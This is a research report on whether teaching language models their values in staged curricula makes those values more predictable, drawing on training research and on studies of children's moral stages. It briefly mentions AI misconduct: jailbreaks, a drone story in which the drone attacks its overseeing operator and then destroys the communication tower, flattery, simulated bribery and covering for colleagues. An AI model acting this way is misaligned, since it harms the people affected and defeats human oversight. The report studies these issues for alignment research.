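# Staged developmental curricula and the predictability of learned AI values

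## What a staged curriculum is and what predictable values would mean

In a staged curriculum, developers train an AI system on material in a deliberate order, with each stage meant to build on the one before, as schools do with arithmetic. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly train on a huge body of shuffled text instead, and leave most of the deliberate teaching about conduct until afterwards. Some researchers would stage values as well as skills. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes teaching simple definitions of honesty early and ethical dilemmas late.

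The hope is that a staged curriculum would make a model's values more predictable. This is hard to test as stated, because "more predictable" can mean several things and a staged curriculum changes several things at once.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | the tokens before it). That sum has no term for conduct, so whatever tendencies the model has at this stage come from regularities in the text.

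Midtraining comes after pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as a shorter, intermediate phase that mixes specialised text, such as code, mathematics and instructions with worked answers, into the general pretraining data. The model still learns to predict the next token. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with examples of good answers, goes on to pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward signal makes successful ones more likely.

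The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose data and code are all public. Before post-training, the model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining (under 2% as much), and another 50 to 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents.

The phases are also less distinct than their names suggest. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that one loss function can cover them all, provided the reinforcement learning takes a form in which the model in effect fits its own successful answers. The phases then differ in the share of text that comes from each source. Conventional training takes all its text from one source, then switches abruptly to the next. On this view, a staged curriculum is a plan for changing these shares over time.

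"Undifferentiated pretraining" means pretraining on a shuffled corpus with no planned order of concepts or norms, and it only roughly describes what large developers do now. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) divides pretraining into a long stable period and a final "annealing" period in which developers typically favour high-quality text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a data mixture that was adjusted continuously over a run of 12.5 trillion tokens. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as widely used in leading systems.

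Ettinger and colleagues call the training sequence for Olmo 3 a "data curriculum", and in the loose modern sense it is one. The term used to mean a gradual rise in difficulty or diversity, but as Liu and colleagues note, it now covers almost any strategic ordering. The later phases of Olmo 3 concentrate on mathematics, code, reasoning and following instructions. This orders the data by subject and quality, whereas the proposals about values involve an order such as teaching a model to keep a promise before teaching it what to do when two promises conflict.

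### Staging the learner as well as the lessons

Developers can stage the learner's capacity as well as the text it learns from. *CLIMB* (2023), a project on small language models inspired by infants, applied curricula to the vocabulary and the training objective as well as to the data. *ZGCM-1* (2026) increased how much text its model could take in at once, in steps up to 64,000 and then 256,000 tokens. For a robot, the equivalent might be a camera that starts blurred and sharpens later, or joints that are locked at first.

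Freedom is also separate from ability. A parent holds a child's hand at the kerb long after the child can see and walk well. A language model has almost no freedom during pretraining, since its guesses never change what it reads next. It has more in reinforcement learning, where its own answers become training material, and more still as an agent with a company's credit card. A developer could stage freedom by widening the model's permissions only after it had behaved well under narrower ones.

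Real training runs tend to combine these. As the window grew in *ZGCM-1*, the share of text about multi-step tasks and tool use rose from 1.5% to 3.3%, and the share of replayed pretraining text fell from 13% to 9%. If the final model had turned out more careful than its predecessor, nobody could have told whether the longer window or the new mix was the cause.

### Values as tendencies in choice

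"Values" here means the consistent tendencies a model shows when it chooses between actions or takes a stance. For example, a model might receive a hundred requests, varied in topic and tone, in which inventing a source would please the user. A model that declines to invent one in 97 of them has a value in this sense, but a model that declines in 50, with no pattern anyone can find, does not, even if its answers praise honesty.

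This definition takes no position on whether the model experiences anything. Aydin and colleagues also leave open whether the "I" of a model raised their way would be a person or a stable simulation of one. A value doesn't have to be good to fit the definition. A model that flatters every user has a very predictable value, so evidence that values are predictable doesn't show that a model is safe. A model's actions can also differ from the stances it takes. It might condemn bribery in an essay and then pay a bribe when it runs a simulated business, so testing one gives only limited evidence about the other.

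### Measuring predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety. Its main illustration is six imaginary self-driving systems that would rank equally on a league table because they all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger can forecast the first system's performance from the route and the second's from the weather. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern.

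For values, predictability comes down to four things that researchers can measure.

The first is stability under later training or pressure. Developers and their customers keep training models after the models have learned their values, and some users try to argue or trick a model out of them. Stability is measured by comparing the model's choices before and after. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained models further in five separate runs with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied between the five copies, in some cases a lot.

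Another measure is whether anyone can identify the value from the model's internal state. *Formal Raising* (2026) traces this difficulty to Alan Turing, who proposed educating a "child machine" and recognized that its teacher might not fully understand its internal state. The standard tool is the linear probe. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations h. A probe computes a weighted sum of them plus a constant, w·h + b, and converts the result into a probability that the sentence has some property, such as describing a dishonest act. Researchers fit the weights w on labelled examples, then test the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it.

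*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) gives a careful example of a staged curriculum. The researchers trained a small language model in six successive stages on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing their names with meaningless aliases. They then fitted probes on 80% of the people from two of the stages and tested them on the other 20%. The probes distinguished first-stage people from last-stage people with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers mixed all six datasets from the start, accuracy fell to chance (50%).

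That control matters because a probe can find patterns that aren't there. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note that a probe trained only to get labels right can succeed even on random activations. They add a penalty for complexity to prevent this. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, so a model could represent dishonesty very clearly and still lie.

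The third measure, generalization, concerns how a model handles cases that training didn't cover, and how far those cases are from training matters a good deal. Song and colleagues tested their models on new logic puzzles of familiar sizes, and separately on puzzles larger than any in training. A test of values needs a similar distance from training. If the lessons on honesty were all conversations, the interesting test is whether the model fills in a maintenance log truthfully when working as an agent.

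The last kind of predictability is agreement between repeated runs. van der Wal and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, varying only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the make-up of each batch of text. Average accuracy was very similar across seeds, with two outliers among the fifty runs. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker, and two models with the same score often got different questions wrong. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly on a four-option test, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer about five times in eight.

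These were small models, with at most 410 million parameters (weights), and the problem may be smaller in larger ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs with different seeds diverge, and that larger models then converge again faster, while smaller ones never do. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases, which are closer to values because they are at least tendencies in choosing. Across three seeds with identical instruction data, some biases were near zero in one run and much higher in another.

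### Two methods with the same average

Suppose a developer tries two training methods, five runs each, and measures how often each finished model makes a bad choice on the same test. The first method gives 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11%. The second gives 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18%. Both average 10%, so they are equally safe on average, but the first is more predictable. Its standard deviation, which van der Wal and colleagues use to measure stability across seeds, is about 0.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the second. If the developer can tolerate a rate of up to 12%, all five models from the first method pass, but two from the second fail.

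The second method could be better if the developer trains five models, tests them all and keeps the one that scores 2%. This works if the developer can afford five runs and the test catches the bad choices that matter. The second condition seems doubtful to me, because the main reason to want predictable values is to cover situations that nobody thought to test.

### Order, dose and recency

Suppose a developer writes ten billion tokens of stories about honesty, adds them at the end of pretraining, and gets a more honest model. The cause could be dose, since the model has now read more about honesty. It could be recency, since the model read the stories last and networks tend to lose earlier learning when they train on something new (catastrophic forgetting). Or it could be order, since the stories may have built on concepts already in place. Only order would support a staged curriculum.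 A rival idea is that early lessons matter most, because networks have a critical period after which experience counts for less. That is also a claim about timing, and differences in dose can easily produce the same effect.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses γ(t) for the share of special text in the mix at step t of a run that lasts T steps. The dose is the area under γ(t), and recency is how much of that area lies close to T. Order is which curve rises first when there are at least two, one for simple norms and one for hard cases.

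The researchers kept the total amount of special text, in their case mathematics, fixed and moved it earlier or later in training. The best timing depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. With a constant rate, saving all the mathematics for a final block gave the lowest prediction error on mathematical text among the schedules that switch abruptly to a new mix. When the rate fell throughout this part of training, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with general text worked better.

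Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning rate acts as a hidden weight on every document, because each update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient. In their standard set-up, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, which makes the last steps 300 times smaller than the largest ones, other things being equal. Two lessons of the same length can therefore change the model by very different amounts, depending on when they occur. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), researchers put the same high-quality text into different tenths of a run and found that the best position could come well before the end.

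The same confusion affects probe results. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an old dataset as a seventh stage, its average activation moved to the "most recent" end of the line. When they tripled the training on one stage, its activation moved in the same direction. So a probe that detects honesty more easily in a staged model may be detecting extra or late training. But thirty further passes over all the data mixed together only cut the probes' accuracy to about 63%, still above chance, so the original sequence left a trace that equal later exposure didn't remove. These experiments used facts about people with made-up names, so they don't show whether values leave similar traces.

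### The same data forwards, backwards and shuffled

To separate the effect of order from the effect of dose, researchers can train identical networks on identical text, one from simple to hard, one from hard to simple, and one in shuffled order. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) set out the reversed and random conditions for image classifiers, and *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared all three orders under the same pacing, the rule for how fast the pool of examples grows.

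With a growing pool, however, order also affects dose, because the text that enters first is repeated most. Sorting the text once and training on it in a single pass avoids this. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used this method with a fixed set of text samples in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, and ran one of their orderings in reverse as a check.

If the forward run beats the shuffle and the backward run doesn't, direction probably matters. If both beat it, the benefit more likely comes from grouping similar material together. Recency could also affect the results, because the forward run ends on hard cases and the backward run on simple ones. Researchers should therefore score the two kinds of case separately. If each network does best on the kind it was trained on last, recency is the likelier explanation. They can also finish every run with the same shuffled material and check which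 differences between runs remain.

Even then, Elgaar and Amiri point out that sorting by difficulty also sorts by source; one of their orderings put programming sites early and general web pages late. Moral texts would have the same problem, with children's stories at one end and law journals at the other. When a curriculum stops before the hardest text, the effect of selecting easier text can also be mistaken for an effect of order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took only the text that a curriculum had used up to its best point and shuffled it. The shuffled subset beat the full random baseline, so leaving out the hardest text helped by itself, but the ordered version did better still.

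Chance can also make two orderings look different. Elgaar and Amiri trained three seeds per ordering only for their two smallest models, which is understandable, since three orders with five seeds each already means fifteen pretraining runs. But one run per order can't support a claim about agreement between runs. With the erratic method in the example above, the forward run could easily score 6% and the shuffled run 14% even if order made no difference.

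## The proposal to raise language models in stages

The idea of educating a machine is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine to converse like an adult, and suggested building a simpler "child machine" and teaching it instead. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and hoped this would make it easy to program something similar. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another.

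Turing had tried teaching a small machine by reward and punishment, and thought this could only be part of the method. If a teacher uses nothing else, the amount of information the pupil gets can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was punished for every wrong guess, would be punished many times before learning it. So the machine also needed instructions in some language. Much the same is true of language models, since one reward for a whole answer carries far less information than a page of text.

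Turing wanted to produce intelligence rather than good conduct, and he did not propose a sequence of moral lessons. But he thought a teacher might predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent while knowing very little about its inner workings.

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj added moral stages in *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, a 2008 workshop paper for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as broadly capable as a person). Their scheme combines Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of how people reason about justice with Carol Gilligan's work on empathy. It has four stages, which Goertzel and Pitt (2012) reprint in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. A "pre-ethical" system shows no consistent regard for others. A system with "conventional" ethics understands the Golden Rule and has an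 intuitive sense of fairness. A "mature" system makes its principles coherent and uses reason to decide when to follow empathy. An "enlightened" system gives up moral certainty and will revise even its deepest beliefs.

Goertzel and Bugaj's stages describe the learner, and Goertzel and Pitt advise teachers to fit instruction to the stage the system has reached. An AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers would get little from a lecture on abstract justice, because nothing in its experience would give the words meaning. Goertzel and Pitt planned to let human players teach game characters controlled by OpenCog, their AGI project. They also suggested that habits of attention formed by early ethical teaching would fade slowly and might resist being replaced by unethical ones, but they had no experiment to support this claim about stability.

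### Rewriting the corpus as a life

Aydin and colleagues apply the idea to language models in an opinion piece published in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2026. They call current alignment "lipstick on a pig" because a model gets most of its skills and patterns of reasoning in pretraining, and developers then add a thin layer of good behaviour that users can get around with a cunning prompt (a jailbreak). They would keep next-token prediction but change the training text in five ways.

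The first change Aydin and colleagues propose is to present the whole corpus as the experience of a single "I". Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for instance, the "I" would mention that it is reading the book today. An ordinary corpus has a vast number of authors, and a model trained on it can imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues hope that their model would come to treat this "I" as its default role.

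The corpus would also present knowledge as lived experience. The model might read about a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and talks about stewardship along the way, instead of reading an encyclopedia entry on forestry. For social interaction, the corpus would include scripted dialogues in which the "I" is a student, friend or family member. In one sample, the grandfather says that people return kindness, and the "I" agrees.

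The fourth element is scaffolded order, which this report calls a staged curriculum. For honesty, the model would first read simple definitions during training, then historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and finally complex dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The last element is commitment to values from the first token of training. The authors suspect that by the time post-training begins, it may already be too late for deep alignment.

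Aydin and colleagues give order the least detail of the five, with only one paragraph and one row of a table. They don't say when a stage should end, how much text it should contain or whether early lessons should return later. These choices determine how much training each lesson gets and how late in training it last appears, so two developers could both follow the proposal and run quite different experiments. The phrase "from the first token" also needs interpretation, because a network with random weights can't distinguish a definition of honesty from a recipe. Aydin and colleagues accept that basic language ability has to come first.

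*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a small experiment relevant to the proposal's first-person element. A language model wrote immediate first-person reactions to 173 everyday situations, each reaction from the standpoint of one of six beliefs. The finding that training on these reactions can instil the beliefs supports the idea that a model can pick up an outlook from how a narrator reacts. But the corpus paired the reactions with neutral replies, not with third-person versions of the same material, so the experiment can't show that the first person made the difference.

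### Why entwined values might be harder to remove

On this account, an attacker can strip away an ordinary model's thin layer of good behaviour and keep its skills. A model raised in stages would have learned every fact and skill through the same first-person narrator, along with that narrator's values. Aydin and colleagues expect this to make it harder for the model to use its knowledge against its values. They speak of models that "couldn't even function" without those values.

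If the same weights served both values and knowledge, later training that made the model dishonest would have to change weights it also needs for chemistry or arithmetic. But next-token prediction doesn't force a network to share weights in this way. After the opening sentence about reading *Moby Dick*, the rest of the text is the same novel as before, and the network can predict it with little help from the narrator's character. The grandfather's forestry lesson ties facts and values together more closely, though a network might still learn the facts about trees separately from the grandfather's kindness.

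Aydin and colleagues report no experiment and describe their aim as providing food for thought. They don't list predictions either, but their argument implies several that researchers could test:

- It should take more harmful training, or more elaborate jailbreaks, to make a raised model dishonest than a conventional model of equal ability.
- When an attack by further training does succeed, the raised model should lose unrelated skills along with its honesty.
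- Asking a raised model to play other characters should change its choices less.
- If a conventional "teacher" model writes the corpus, the student trained on it should resist attack better than the teacher.
- Value-laden text should have more lasting effects from the start of pretraining than the same amount added later.
- A model that reads the rewritten corpus in order should have more stable values than one that reads it shuffled.
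- A raised model should be harder to adapt to a very different role, even a harmless one.

The loss of skills is the most distinctive of these. Suppose researchers take a conventional model and a raised one that both score 80% on a mathematics test, and train each until it lies in 60% of test cases. If the conventional model then scores 79% and the raised one 60%, the raised model's honesty was probably entangled with its mathematical ability. If both score 79%, the raised model's honesty was separable, even if it took longer to remove. Long training on anything can damage old skills, so the researchers would also need to give copies of both models an equal amount of harmless training as a control.

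Most of these predictions could come true even if staging has no benefit. A teacher model that rewrites a whole corpus will probably remove a lot of cruelty and add a lot of moral commentary, which changes how much of each the training data contains. Only a comparison between ordered and shuffled versions of the rewritten corpus would isolate the effect of order.

### Values that a program can check

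Under this proposal, a model absorbs its values from stories, much as a child can become decent without being able to recite a moral code. This avoids the hard problem of writing the code down, but leaves developers with nothing to inspect. In response, *Formal Raising* (Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, October 2026) proposes writing selected values as explicit properties that a computer can check, and using the checks during and after training.

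Each property has a priority and may also be marked as a hard rule. For an action a, the program counts V_Π(a), the number of properties at priority Π that a violates. To choose between two actions, it compares their counts from the highest priority down and picks the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ, however many violations that action has at lower levels.

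In the paper's example, an attacker asks where someone is. A truthful answer violates protection of life, which has priority 100, while a lie violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program selects the lie because it has no violations at level 100 and the truthful answer has one. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records that the lie violated truthfulness. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can step in.

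Hard rules take precedence over all priorities. The sample program makes non-discrimination a hard rule but protection of life an ordinary priority, so it would choose a non-discriminatory action that endangers a life over a discriminatory one that saves it. Few people would want that result, though Drechsler and Plump present the ranking only as an illustration. Anyone can find the problem by reading a short table. If a model had absorbed the same ranking from stories, the problem might stay hidden until such a situation arose, and I think this is the best argument for their approach.

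*Formal Raising* also suggests using the checks in a staged curriculum. Developers could use the program to label training examples or filter a model's proposed actions, and could turn conflicts and undecided cases into progressively harder lessons. The paper presents only a small demonstration in the programming language C and does not train a language model.

The program works on yes-or-no inputs such as "this action is a deliberate lie", which a separate step has to derive from a real conversation. If that step mistakes emotional pressure for friendly advice, the program's conclusion will follow logically from a false premise. Drechsler and Plump also consider it unrealistic, with current techniques, to verify everything inside a large language model. Their method therefore gives developers a written standard for forecasting and checking a model's choices, but doesn't make the values in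 the model's weights easier to read.

### Staging freedom instead of lessons

Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also takes parenting as a model, but in *Raising AI* (2026) he proposes giving AI systems autonomy in three stages. In Conformity, a system with narrow abilities follows strict rules. In Consultation, the system has broader abilities, and people explain and negotiate. In Collaboration, people work as partners with systems that surpass them in some domains. The psychologist Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, also looks to parents and other caregivers for help in aligning AI with human goals.

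Shah's claim is about the relationship between people and AI, and doesn't depend on AI being a child or conscious. One reason for the proposal is that strict rules can fail against a system that pursues its goal hard enough. Shah gives the example of a story, which may have been only a thought experiment, about a drone that attacks the human operator who can veto its strikes. When its developers penalise that, the drone destroys the operator's communication tower instead.

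A developer could apply Shah's stages to a model trained on shuffled text, or give a raised model full autonomy on its first day. The stages might limit the damage from bad values while people gather evidence, but they don't by themselves make the values more predictable. Good conduct under close supervision is weak evidence of how a model will behave without it. In Shah's summary of the argument, a system moves to the next stage because its capability has grown rather than because it has a record of good conduct.

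### Whether upbringing needs inborn machinery

The oldest objection to this proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. His *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) opens with a science-fiction plot in which the heroes pull a lever off an alien ship, install it in their own, and find that their ship can now dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing likewise depends on the machinery behind it, a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution.

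Yudkowsky rejects Turing's hope that a child's mind is like a nearly blank notebook, and he argues from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to the fur. The cold seems to be the whole cause only because the machinery is hidden. Children's responses to their surroundings are just as complex, and aren't always imitation. For example, children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages develop a fully grammatical one, called a creole. Returning kindness for kindness may be another inborn response, and a machine without it could have excellent parents and turn out no kinder.

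Goertzel and Pitt favour staged teaching but share some of this doubt. They trace human empathy partly to touch in infancy and to breathing in time with other people, so they see no reason to expect a human-like goal system to produce predictable or positive results in a robot or a chat program. They recommend explicit, ranked goals instead.

The best reply is that language models do have a built-in response to their environment, because developers train them to predict text. A model doesn't need an instinct to return kindness if the "I" in its training text is kind and it learns to continue in the same way. A contributor to the online discussion *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* points out that a child's reward function is in the child's own head, so parents control only some of its inputs. Developers choose the training objective, which gives them a kind of control that parents lack.

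This reply seems to show that a corpus can shape conduct, but it helps much less with the rest of the proposal. A model that learns to predict a dialogue learns the grandfather's lines as well as the narrator's, and in the lessons on corruption it also learns the corrupt official's. Nothing guarantees that the model will adopt the narrator's conduct. *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, an earlier essay by Bugaj and Goertzel, similarly warns that AGIs that learn by imitation could pick up people's hypocrisy along with their principles.

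The objection is also stronger against the order of the curriculum than against its content. Simple rules may help young children partly because their brains are still maturing. If so, the benefit depends on an inborn timetable. A standard language model has no such timetable, and its number of weights stays the same throughout training.

### Mistakes that become hard to correct

If values learned early are hard to remove, mistakes learned early will be hard to remove too. Suppose a developer's stories about loyalty accidentally teach a model to cover up for its colleagues. The more tightly that tendency is bound to the model's skills, the harder it will be to correct.

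*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a framework for changing a model's values in which developers first try the methods that take fewer resources. A value is "pre-train locked" if none of these methods shifts it far enough. The remaining option, which takes the most resources, is further pretraining on a selected corpus. Developers would score documents by how close their values are to the target on a map based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They would then keep the close ones and reduce the share that reinforces the unwanted value.

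Aydin and colleagues discuss a related concern, that companies want a neutral base model which they can adapt to many products. They answer that a product is worth little if a clever prompt can subvert it, and that a model pretrained without chosen values is hardly neutral anyway. Both points are fair, but neither helps a developer who has chosen the wrong values or expressed the right ones badly. They also suggest that early and late alignment could each make up for the other's flaws. Late alignment can correct early values only if those values can still be changed, yet their main argument is that early values should be hard to change. Turing noticed the same trade-off, writing that if learned processes were completely certain, "they could not be unlearnt".

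### Teachers with shallow values

Aydin and colleagues would use existing language models to rewrite the corpus, since no group of people could do it. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working full time would need about 150,000 years just to read the pretraining text of a model like Olmo 3. But Aydin and colleagues describe these same existing models as "lipstick on a pig" because they consider the models' values superficial.

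Aydin and colleagues argue that jailbreaks mostly happen when malicious users attack a model. A teacher model in a protected setting has no such users, so it should behave well throughout, and the student would see only the teacher's text. The student would then learn the teacher's values together with its knowledge, and hold them more deeply. They compare this to the teacher being "reborn" as a more morally stable version of itself.

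The protected setting deals with values that are shallow because they give way under attack. Values can also be shallow because they are patchy. A teacher might handle familiar questions about honesty well but flatter the user in long conversations, or give different answers to the same medical dilemma from one day to the next. The protected setting would not prevent this, because it happens without an attacker. The late stages of the curriculum seem most exposed, because a teacher with patchy values is most likely to be inconsistent on dilemmas in medicine and law, and the student would have no other source to learn from at that point.

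The checks in *Formal Raising* could catch some of these errors, but at this scale another language model would probably have to decide which passages contain a lie or manipulation, and its judgement could have the same gaps. A more practical safeguard would be to have several different teachers rewrite the same sample of passages, then compare the versions before training starts. This would expose inconsistencies between the teachers, but not faults they all share.

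## Stages of moral development in children and the objections to them

The case for teaching a machine its values in stages relies on research about children. Goertzel and Bugaj based their ethical stages partly on Lawrence Kohlberg's. Aydin and colleagues put definitions of honesty before dilemmas, which follows a common account of how children develop. That account comes largely from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and from Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's work. Later psychologists have challenged much of it.

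### Piaget's two stages and Kohlberg's six

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget told children about two boys. One broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and the other broke one while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he broke more cups, while older children judged each boy by his intentions. Crain (1985) explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that Piaget's findings mostly fit two stages. Children under 10 or 11 treat rules as fixed by adults or by God, whereas older children think people can change a rule if everyone agrees.

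Kohlberg extended this to adolescents. He first interviewed 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about a series of dilemmas. In the best-known one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist charges $2,000 for the one drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price. The druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

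Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave and ignored the verdict. He sorted the reasons into six stages at three levels.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Authorities allow it and don't punish it |
| Preconventional | 2 | It serves one's own interests, often through a fair exchange |
| Conventional | 3 | A good person with caring motives would do it |
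| Conventional | 4 | It upholds the law and keeps society working |
| Postconventional | 5 | It respects basic rights and rules that people could freely agree to |
| Postconventional | 6 | It follows principles of justice that give everyone equal respect |

At the preconventional level, a child at stage 1 typically says Heinz was wrong because stealing is bad and gets you punished. At the conventional level, many people at stage 4 also say he was wrong, but because they think society would collapse if everyone broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason. At the postconventional level, one young man said that life matters more than property, that Heinz should do the same for a stranger, and that the judge should punish him lightly to preserve the law.

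The first two answers give the same verdict but have little else in common. A child at stage 1 can also approve of the theft, for instance because Heinz asked first and didn't take anything big. So an interviewer can learn almost nothing about a person's stage from a yes or no alone.

### What makes it a stage theory

Kohlberg claimed that everyone passes through the stages in the same order and never skips one. The first two major studies to follow the same teenagers over time gave ambiguous results, since some seemed to skip a stage and others moved backwards. Kohlberg then revised his scoring manual, which he already thought paid too much attention to the content of answers. He and his colleagues developed the new version using seven boys from the original sample and tested it on 51 others, whom they had interviewed repeatedly over 20 years. Nobody skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed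 signs of moving back. Keeping the two groups separate was good practice, but redefining the stages after people have broken the order makes the claim harder to refute.

He also held that each stage is a unified way of thinking, so that someone who reasons about Heinz in terms of law will reason about promises in the same way. Across nine dilemmas, people answered at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Crain considers this fairly consistent, but anyone who used a person's main stage to predict the stage of their next answer would be wrong about a third of the time.

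The last claim is that each stage incorporates the ones before it. An adult at stage 4 still sees that Heinz meant well, but puts the needs of society first. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) tested this by asking 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort nine arguments about a dilemma from simplistic to wise. Despite large individual differences, the best-fitting order put each stage above the one before. People agreed more about the low-stage arguments than about the high-stage ones, as one would expect if they can recognize the flaws in ways of thinking they have outgrown.

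But one ranking study, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein's *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, found no clear order of stages when it repeated an earlier study with 234 people and a questionnaire about moral issues. Style can also distort the results. According to Berkowitz's *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, Moran and Joniak found in 1979 that people preferred lower-stage arguments to higher-stage ones when the lower-stage ones were worded more elaborately. Boom and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their statements similar in length and checking that sentence complexity didn't rise significantly with the stage.

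Stage 6 had the weakest evidence. Researchers couldn't find people who consistently reasoned at that stage, and Kohlberg dropped it from the scoring manual. In 1980 he wrote that perhaps "it was all my imagination in the first place".

### Trying to move children up a stage

Kohlberg thought that children work out each new stage themselves when discussion exposes the flaws in their present one, rather than being taught it directly by parents and teachers. His colleagues took this to mean that children should benefit most from arguments one stage above their own, and several of them ran experiments to test the idea. These experiments are the closest that research on people has come to testing a staged moral curriculum.

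Elliot Turiel ran the first of these studies in 1966, with fewer than fifty boys of 12 and 13. After an initial interview, some boys heard arguments one stage below their own, some one stage above, and some two stages above, while a control group heard none. In a later interview, the boys who had heard arguments one stage above their own did better than the others. But Berkowitz points out that they had hardly advanced. The control group had declined, and Turiel subtracted that decline from the other boys' scores, which made almost no change look like a gain. The boys also had only one session, and Turiel later criticized the study.

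In a similar 1973 experiment, children who heard arguments one stage above their own gained more than the others when Keasey tested them the next day. The advantage had disappeared among children tested after two weeks.

In a 1982 study, Lawrence Walker tried to make children skip a stage. Some schoolchildren heard arguments one stage above their own, and others heard arguments two stages above. Both kinds of argument helped about equally, and the children who heard the harder ones still moved up to the next stage without skipping it. The results fit Kohlberg's fixed order but counted against the advice to pitch lessons exactly one stage up.

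Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, applied the idea in 12 weekly discussions with a Sunday-school class of sixth graders. The children argued about cases such as a father who takes a stranger's car by force to get his injured son to hospital. Blatt encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class, and over half the children moved up a full stage. Later attempts usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, though these were still larger than the gains in comparison classes.

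It isn't clear that arguments from the next stage produced the gains. Berkowitz examined the published transcripts and found that Blatt mostly pointed out contradictions and raised complications, and said very little that anyone could score for stage. Middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions with no leader.

Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977) had ordinary teachers lead the discussions in a larger programme, reported in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*. Students' reasoning changed substantially in some classrooms and not in others. One variable linked to change was the number of discussions. Another, by Berkowitz's account, was the range of stages at which classmates reasoned, with students doing better in more mixed classes. If anything, a mixed class resembles a shuffled corpus more than a staged one, since students hear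 arguments from several stages in the same hour.

The gap in stage between discussion partners may also matter. Berkowitz and two colleagues paired undergraduates for five discussions over about two months. Students progressed most when their partner was a third of a stage ahead, rather than level with them or between two-thirds and a full stage ahead. That supports giving learners material slightly more advanced than their own reasoning. However, none of these researchers gave different groups the same arguments in rising, falling and shuffled order of stage, so they tested the difficulty of the lessons but not their order.

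### Critics of general stages

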